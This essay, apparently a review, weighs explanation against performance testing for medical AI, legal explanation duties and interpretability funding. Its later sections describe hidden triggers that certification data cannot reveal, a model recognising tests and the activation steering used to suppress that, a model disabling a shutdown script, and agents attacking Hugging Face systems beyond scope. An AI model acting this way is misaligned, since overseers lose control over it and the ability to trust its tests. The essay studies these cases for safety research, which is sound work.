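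A model can pass one test and fail the other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 20 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk for them. Past records that the model hasn't seen also show 5 deaths in 100, so its calibration looks perfect. If the hospital then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, deaths among these patients would quadruple.

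Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't expose the danger. Somebody has to notice that the records describe treated patients while the decision concerns untreated ones. London's rule that a system needs validation for its exact use should lead a careful developer to ask about this mismatch. But a direct trial would mean sending asthma patients home, which no doctor should agree to, so the developer would have to reject the model without testing it.

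Caruana's reply is still persuasive, because the researchers found the problem by reading a model rather than by working through such a checklist. London replies that reading the model may give false comfort. Every patient's survival in those records depended partly on treatment, so correcting the graph for asthma leaves similar distortions elsewhere. A doctor who has corrected that graph may then trust the model for a decision that its data does not support.

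### Problems that nobody has fully specified

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) consider an explanation unnecessary when unacceptable results have no serious consequences. They also consider it unnecessary when people have studied a problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. Their examples include systems that sort mail by postal code and systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

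"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that people haven't fully stated what they want from the system. This differs from uncertainty. A hospital that tests a system on only 100 urgent cases will have an uncertain estimate of the miss rate, but it can calculate a confidence interval. That interval won't reflect errors on patients without chest tubes if the hospital never thought to test the system on them.

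Safety is one of their examples, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is a mismatched objective. A clinical system might select the treatment that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. The system could perform its stated task very accurately, and more testing on that task would not reveal the problem.

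This condition explains why LeCun and Caruana could both be partly right. Tests work well for the errors that people know to look for, and explanations can suggest what else to test. Under this condition, long and successful use can also make an explanation unnecessary, which supports much of LeCun's position. Waymo's injury record is evidence of this kind for city streets, but it did not justify the same trust in how its cars would handle the freeway closures.

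It is hard to tell when a problem is completely specified, because a hospital can't list the types of failure it hasn't thought of. But it can count how many types appear in use that weren't on its list. If six new types appear in the first year and none in the third, the list is probably becoming more complete, at least until the scanners, patients or model change.

### From an accurate model to a better decision

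An accurate model helps patients only if people act on its output sensibly. Hatherley and his co-authors' case rests largely on this gap, and it can be put as a simple formula. If a hospital has U urgent findings, a model misses a share m of them and doctors catch a share c of those misses, then

missed findings = U · m · (1 − c)

Suppose radiologists at the hypothetical hospital review every image together with the system's verdict. The black box misses 5% of the 2,000 urgent findings, or 100, and the radiologists catch 30 of those. A more readable system misses 8%, or 160, but its reasons help the radiologists catch 96. The readable system is less accurate on its own, but it leaves 64 findings missed, compared with 70 for the black box. This assumes that radiologists never overturn a correct verdict. The readable system gives the better result only if they catch more than about 56% of its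 misses.

Hatherley and colleagues give reasons why opacity might reduce a model's benefit. Users reject an algorithm's advice more often when they find the algorithm opaque, and experts are especially likely to do so, even when following the advice would improve their results. In interviews, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions for them to judge. Knowing why the system had picked a region could matter more to them than the system's accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues therefore suggest that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be, in London's phrase, a lethal prejudice.

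They don't show how often this happens. They also cite a study of citizens' juries that suggests the public may even agree with London. Jurors were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

Buijsman gives more evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. In one experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each decision, which suggests that the more accurate AI made them careless.

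In a study of 758 management consultants, GPT-4 improved performance by 40% on product ideas, a task it does well. On business problems for which it lacked some of the context, consultants using it did 23% worse than those working without it. A short training session made this worse, with a drop of 29% for those who had it and 16% for those who didn't.

Another of his examples is harder to interpret. People judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of an AI that was 86% accurate. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the AI and 53.9% with it, and they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Buijsman attributes the lack of improvement to this stubbornness. But if all these figures describe the same set of answers, people must have dropped at least 64% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and accepted at most 17% of its corrections when it was right. More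 likely, the AI made more mistakes on the reviews people saw than its general accuracy suggests, so the experiment is weak evidence that people ignore good advice.

These studies show that a buyer should test people and system together, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people which features influenced the model's output barely changed their reliance on it or their performance. He points out that these explanations also didn't help people predict the model's outputs, so he thinks they didn't produce real understanding. He finds more promise in a few studies whose explanations made an answer easier to check.

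In one study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, and others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and relied on it just as much after it began to make more mistakes. The result is encouraging for explanations of puzzle answers, where a person can follow each step and spot the error. Nobody has a comparable explanation for a network that reads X-rays, because its computation can't be turned into steps that a radiologist could check.

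Buijsman and London are closer on outcomes than the titles of their papers suggest. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better final decisions despite these difficulties, his argument about outcomes gives no reason to reject it. London already asks for trials that measure what happens to patients. Such a trial would include doctors who ignore good advice and doctors who follow bad advice.

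### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The aspirin argument depends on a model being enough like a drug, and Cinà and colleagues think the comparison is poor. They point out that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. A patient can take a tablet without knowing what it does, but only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to control the ways it can go wrong. Cinà and colleagues also say that medicine's tolerance of unexplained drugs isn't something to be proud of, and that researchers should still try to learn why treatments work.

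Updates create a bigger difference between drugs and neural networks. An aspirin tablet made this year contains the same compound as one made 50 years ago, so old trials still apply to it. A supplier can replace a network that reads X-rays overnight and keep the product's name, but the retrained version may behave differently on unfamiliar images even if it is just as accurate. Strictly, then, trials of the old version don't apply to the new one.

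London's argument still holds if the hypothetical hospital treats each update as a new product and validates it again. However, monthly updates would arrive faster than the hospital could test them. It could refuse most of them, as a regulator would refuse a drug whose recipe changed every month, but it would then miss the improvements.

Changing inputs are a problem for drugs too. London notes that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and that doctors have to judge how age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. Some knowledge of mechanism helps them. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the body can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such patients. Nobody understands an X-ray network well enough to predict its performance on a new scanner, so the hospital has to measure that performance before relying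 on the system for the scanner's images.

Cinà and colleagues also think that London's side relies too heavily on trials. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results can soon go out of date. Most drugs fail in trials even when a theory supports them, so Cinà and colleagues are wary of starting many trials of tools whose workings are entirely unknown. Explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins, or choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's two groups.

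This is a good use for explanations because a trial still follows. If a heatmap wrongly makes a model look sound, the trial can catch the mistake. A developer might also discard a useful model because its pattern looks strange, and that error is harder to catch because the model never reaches a trial.

### A theorem about what test data can't reveal

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) claim to prove that performance evidence can't be enough. They construct two models, one sound and one unsound, that get identical results on every measure that depends only on a model's inputs and outputs and the correct labels in the certification data, the data used to approve it. These measures include accuracy, calibration and the coverage guarantees of conformal prediction.

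The proof uses a feature v that is always zero in the certification data. It could stand for a mark that only a future scanner will print on its images. Let the sound model give each image x a score s(x), and let the flawed model give it

s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x)

where W is a large number. Since v is always zero during certification, the two models produce identical scores on every test image. No statistic computed from those scores can tell them apart, so any alarm based on one goes off equally often for both. When the new scanner arrives and v becomes 1, the flawed model's score jumps by W and many of its answers change.

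The models differ in their derivatives with respect to v. If v rose slightly, the flawed model's score would change at rate W, while the sound one's would stay the same, so an inspector who reads the derivatives can see the flaw before v appears. Shakhovska and colleagues also cover the case in which v varies a little during certification. When its standard deviation was no more than 0.1, coverage for the two models differed by less than 0.005, but their derivatives remained clearly different.

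They conclude that if a supplier gives customers no access to a model's internals, nobody outside the company can certify the model against this kind of failure. To make outside certification possible, the supplier would have to allow an audit or deposit the weights with a third party.

The theorem is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes that testers only use data in which v is zero. A tester who added the mark to some images would see the scores jump, with no need to look inside the model. The paper excludes this test by definition, because those images don't come from the certification data. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped the left-right markers on X-rays.

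Derivatives can miss such a flaw too. Suppose the flawed model's extra term is

W · max(0, v(x) − 0.5)

Near v = 0 this term is zero and flat, so the two models have the same scores and derivatives on all the certification data. When v becomes 1, the score still jumps by W/2. Deep networks contain many max(0, z) units, so this is a realistic design for a hidden trigger. An inspector might still find the trigger by studying the weights, but only by working out what that part of the network does.

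The theorem does limit London's argument. A million test images without the mark provide no evidence about images with it. Testers have to think of the mark before they can test for it, but somebody inspecting the model might find a sensitivity that no tester had thought of. The planted-flaw exercise in the previous section supports this, since the one team that failed to find the flaw could only exchange messages with the model.

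### Microsoft's diagnosis study

A medical study from October 2026 is a test case for how much trust performance evidence can justify. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study alongside a paper in the journal *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

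EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. A version designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the complex cases.

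With 304 cases, chance might move a score of 83% by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. MAI-DxO is much better than these doctors at this task. If the choice were between the system and one generalist working alone on such a case, refusing to use the system just because nobody can explain how it works would look like the prejudice that London describes.

Hospitals rarely face that choice. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, whereas the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes the same point.

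The cases were also simulated. A written case supplies a clear answer when the system asks a question, while a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Nobody received treatment, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner. The system got 17% of the complex cases wrong, and the study doesn't show whether those errors would have been dangerous or how doctors would have responded to them.

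The study therefore doesn't meet London's own standard, which requires a prospective trial in the setting where doctors will use the system. Microsoft plans a step toward such a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent ones. Meeting the standard requires more evidence of performance, which an explanation of what happens inside the models wouldn't provide.

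With MAI-DxO, there is also less need to explain how the system came up with a diagnosis. It requests evidence such as scans and blood tests first, so a doctor can check whether the diagnosis follows from the results. An X-ray network that outputs only a score gives the radiologist nothing comparable to check.

### Contesting a decision

Some reasons for wanting an explanation have nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose a lender's model is right about 99 applicants in 100 and wrongly refuses the hundredth a loan. That person still has an interest in knowing why, and can't use the model's overall accuracy to show that the decision was wrong.

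Buijsman distinguishes several ways a lender's decision could have gone wrong. The lender may have used false data, such as somebody else's debt, or lacked an important fact. The applicant can discover either error by seeing the data, without an explanation of the model. But an applicant may also accept every fact and dispute what the model inferred from them, which requires knowing the model's reasoning.

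Several philosophers think explanations matter even if better procedures wouldn't change any outcome. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, both when they plan ahead and when they try to correct a mistake. Seth Lazar argues that an institution that uses AI to make decisions about people has power over them, and that its authority is legitimate only if it gives them reasons. A hospital could meet all of London's requirements without giving patients the explanations that Vredenburgh and Lazar call for.

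Human decision-makers can't fully explain themselves and often invent reasons afterwards, which is the usual argument against requiring explanations from models. But their stated reasons are still useful. If a loan officer writes that the applicant's income is too low, the applicant can produce a payslip, and a manager can hold the officer to the same rule in the next case. A model's explanation allows this kind of challenge only if the lender will change its decision when the stated reason turns out to be false.

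Publishing a system's purpose, error rates and known biases also helps, because people can then object to the system as a whole. It helps less when someone's complaint is about a single decision.

Buijsman would let institutions keep using black boxes, but recommends giving them roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. In his sepsis example, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart, and the clinician bases the diagnosis on the test results. In another, a health insurer automatically pays claims that its model scores above a threshold. An employee examines every other claim without AI help, so a person can give the reasons for any rejection.

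The insurer's design works because the automated decision is the one that claimants want, and a wrong payment mainly costs the company money. At the hypothetical hospital, by contrast, the system clears images without a human reader, and the dangerous error is to clear one that shows an urgent finding. The patient probably won't contest a "not urgent" result, because nothing about it looks wrong. If a radiologist had to read every image first, the system would save little work. Buijsman's solution therefore suits insurance claims and test suggestions better than automated X-ray reading, where the hospital has to depend on measured miss rates and on finding its errors afterwards.

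### Legal duties to explain

European and American law can require reasons for a decision, however accurate the system that made it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* notes that lawyers still debate what this means. On the reading it discusses, an organisation would explain its choice of model, how it collected the data, which features it did and didn't consider, and what effects it expected, but wouldn't have to give a causal account of each output.

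The EU Court of Justice made the duty more specific in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The agency had to show any information it considered a trade secret to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

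The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Reporting only that the model is 95% accurate could not meet this requirement, but a company could meet it even with a black-box model by changing an input and running the model again.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers performance and explanation in separate articles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty is closer to Buijsman's demand for explainable decisions than to a demand for readable networks.

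In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

A lender with a black-box model could use Shapley values to choose the reasons it gives for refusing a loan, but an applicant might misread them. A feature can have the largest Shapley value even when removing it wouldn't change the prediction, so the lender could name an old debt as the main factor when repaying it wouldn't have got the applicant the loan. The lender can check by removing the debt from the application and running the model again before sending the letter.

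## Dividing research effort between explanation and reliability

Companies, governments and charities have to decide how to divide their funding between new methods for explaining models and new tests and safeguards. Researchers who work on explanation have less time for tests and safeguards, and since early 2025 people in the field have argued openly about how much effort each deserves.

### Amodei's case and the 2027 target

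Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability would help developers set limits on AI's errors in high-stakes uses. His long-run aim is a kind of brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a finished model, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would treat any problems it revealed and scan the model again. He bet that such an "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

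He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the scan might arrive years after the systems for which it is most needed. He therefore urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give the research time to mature. The same dates are also a reason to fund safeguards that developers can use now.

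Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of December 2026, no public result shows that the company has met it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing "is starting to get really hard" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He said auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up.

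The goal is hard to check because Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". If "most" means more than half, the zero-failure formula requires an auditor to find all of five independently chosen flaws. That is a small test, but the flaws would have to resemble the ones that training produces by itself, and auditors mostly practise on flaws planted by colleagues. Meeting the goal also wouldn't achieve what Amodei wants for high-stakes uses, because a method that catches just over half of all flaws can't set a tight limit on a model's errors.

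### The case for spending less

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei in the AI Frontiers commentary in which they call the mechanistic programme misguided. They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast from large-scale patterns rather than by following every molecule, because a system with countless weak interactions is easier to study that way.

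Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation might fill a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to omit the unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

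This is a good argument against a complete explanation, but a partial one can be enough to reject a faulty X-ray network. Ordinary tests can miss unusual cases too, so that part of the argument doesn't favour either kind of research.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they used different text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model did one task, but the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale the work down.

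*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has led to no major innovations. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a record-breaking image classifier. The paper's examples are fair, but they mostly concern better performance, while Amodei's argument depends on limiting errors.

### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that current kinds of research will achieve that for AI far more capable than people. He is just as doubtful about behavioural tests.

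The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal workings. Nanda thinks people who argue this judge interpretability more leniently than methods that rely on a model's answers. Tools for reading activations are inaccurate too, and finding no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* estimates that no explanation so far covers more than 20% to 50% of the small part of a model it is meant to explain.

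Nanda still wants developers to invest in interpretability, because it may catch problems that other checks miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 serious flaws and that inspecting the model's internals misses 50. If the misses are unrelated, using both leaves 10 flaws undetected. If inspection misses every flaw that the tests miss, the total stays at 20. A mediocre method can therefore be well worth funding, but funders need to know how often it finds flaws that the tests miss, not just its overall catch rate.

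Other methods could serve the same purpose. Nanda suggests questioning many copies of a model separately and comparing their answers, or editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

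By then, Nanda's team had shifted its own priorities away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda (2025) described in a talk on December 1, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, and felt that it had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders without learning whether they were useful.

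Researchers on the team now start from a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that indicates progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. When they explore without a task in mind, they aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on them as a direction v for "this is a test". They then subtracted some of that direction while the model ran:

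x ← x − λ·v

Here x is the model's activations and λ sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when its awareness of the test was partly suppressed.

A model that misbehaves in 8% of cases would pass 299 independent tests by luck less than once in a billion attempts, but if it can recognise the tests, it might pass every time.

The 8% doesn't measure how often the model would fail in real use, though. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to show that reduced awareness of the test caused the change in behaviour. The method was also simple and involved little understanding of the network. It resembles the work on broad patterns of activity that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so both camps can count it as a success.

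Some problems don't require looking inside a model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the mathematics, the model always complied.

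### Defences of the ambitious programme

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

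Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it trained new models designed to be easier to read, so the comparison isn't exact. He suggests that the next goal be a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

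Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available. He takes this as room for improvement, but it also means that anyone planning safeguards for the next few years should not count on full understanding.

A reply to his post says the goal is probably impossible, because claiming to understand a model fully requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it. The reply still supports funding most of this research, since the work may apply to very different future systems.

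One reply to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Another reply answers that most progress comes from small improvements. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the pragmatic approach is broadly right but gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped reflecting the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers will keep whatever methods beat a simple baseline and abandon work that increases understanding.

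Newton and Darwin are poor guides for a funder because they are famous for succeeding, and their example doesn't show how many open-ended projects failed. Their success is still a reason to keep some long-term research going, particularly at an organisation that can wait a long time for results.

### Better measurement

Some researchers want better measurement above all. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Barez also led the survey of mechanistic interpretability discussed earlier, so the call comes partly from within that field. In *Maike Osborne*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Osborne writes that the ability to measure AI systems is falling behind the ability to build them. In her view, capable people disagree about what today's models can do, and there is usually too little evidence to settle the matter.

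Both sides of the dispute need this work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* describes a review of 445 benchmarks, many of which had unclear definitions or weak methods of analysis. A reliability claim based on such a benchmark may be worthless. Explanations need measuring as well. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, an article on Barez's survey, lists five things to check: accuracy, completeness, consistency, whether tests can verify the explanation, and how easily people can follow it.

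### A survey of 53 experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has tried to rank research areas by asking specialists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers and received usable answers from 53, or 10.3%, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas from a list of 105 on two five-point scales:

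- importance, or how far they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion
- tractability, or how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score of up to 25. The researchers ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both scales. These are the top four areas and a selection from the two fields in dispute:

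| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting abilities that emerge with scale | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
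| 12 | Mechanistic understanding of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 3 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| 26 | Robustness to underspecification | 4.17 | 3.67 | 15.28 | 6 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 | 7 |
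| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
| 65 | Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |

Neither field ranks higher as a whole. Applied work on interpretability and on evaluation ranks near the top, while circuit analysis and adversarial robustness are in the bottom quarter. Respondents broadly agreed on the value of validating and applying interpretability methods, but they disagreed about circuit analysis more than any other area except one.

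The exact ranks mean little. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning ranks 12th because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped to 27th. The same change would have moved the top area to sixth. The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis varied so much that the average among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.

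A larger sample wouldn't fix every problem. Different people rated different areas, and O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of these respondents from researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so some were probably rating their own work. The $10 million and two-year limits also put long-term research such as Gao's at a disadvantage.

The survey provides even less guidance on medical AI. It concentrated on language models, and the few areas about other systems, including robustness in computer vision, received too few ratings to rank. A funder could reasonably use the results to list projects to examine, especially where many respondents agreed, but not to justify a particular split of a budget.

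### Spending and staffing

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how research money is divided between explanation and reliability. Longterm Wiki puts worldwide spending on interpretability at $75 million to $150 million a year, while the EA Crux Project's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives $10 million to $100 million. Neither source shows how its estimate was made, and the highest figure is 15 times the lowest. Staffing has clearly grown. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says the field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

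Spending on reliability is even harder to count, because much of it is ordinary product testing that companies don't report separately. Some grants are public. O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million from Open Philanthropy for testing agents on realistic tasks, and a later $40 million call for proposals across 21 research areas. These sums show that funders support evaluation, but we can't tell from them how funding is divided between explanation and reliability.

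Governments have named both explanation and reliability research without dividing money between them. According to Longterm Wiki, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability. The plan puts interpretability, control and robustness under one heading.

### Comparing two research programmes

A funder can compare programmes by estimating which failures each could prevent, how soon, and whether the other would prevent them anyway. A rough formula for what one programme adds to the other is

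V = p · (N − q·O) · (T − t)

Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, N is the number of failures a year it would then prevent, and t is the number of years before anyone can use the results. O is the number of failures a year that either programme could prevent, q is the other programme's chance of success, and T is the period the funder cares about. The formula leaves out the delay before the other programme's results arrive.

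This example compares two hypothetical systems over ten years, and all the numbers are invented. A hospital's neural network for reading X-rays misses 100 urgent findings a year. A company's general agent, which can send emails and make payments, takes 100 harmful actions a year. It takes some of these actions only when it detects no sign that it is being tested.

| System | Programme | p | N | O | t | Failures prevented that the other programme wouldn't prevent |
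|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray network | Reliability | 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 1 | 446 |
| X-ray network | Explanation | 0.4 | 50 | 45 | 4 | 34 |
| General agent | Reliability | 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 1 | 350 |
| General agent | Explanation | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 3 | 83 |

For the X-ray network, explanation research adds little because its findings would largely overlap with those from testing. It might reveal the reliance on chest tubes and the trouble with the portable scanner, which together cause 50 misses a year, but separate tests for each scanner and for patients without tubes would expose most of the same errors sooner. The network also has only one task and can't detect a test and change its behaviour in response. Explanation would still be useful for suggesting groups of patients that nobody had thought to test separately.

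The agent has far more ways to fail, and good test results may not carry over to real use. Explanation therefore prevents more failures that reliability work would miss. Reliability work still offers about four times the value for money in this example. The two would be about equal if the explanation programme cost a quarter as much.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap, which a company can partly control. A company that required a person to approve every payment would block many harmful ones, whether or not the agent had recognised a test. If such restrictions raised the overlap from 15 failures a year to 45, explanation would prevent only 39 more failures over the ten years, down from 83. The restrictions would also make the agent slower and less useful, so the case for explanation research is strongest where a company wants to give an agent freedom that it can't safely test.

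An incident in July 2026 illustrates the overlap. OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VandeHei and Allen report that one agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Investigators learned this from the agent's written reasoning, without analyzing its activations. Stronger isolation could have stopped the attack regardless of the agents' reasons.

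These totals compare whole programmes, but a funder usually has to decide where to spend the next million. The first probe for a known kind of misuse may be cheap and very useful, while the tenth may add almost nothing, and the same is true of test sets. Funders could improve their estimates by giving both kinds of team the same flawed models and the same budget, then counting the flaws that only one of them finds.
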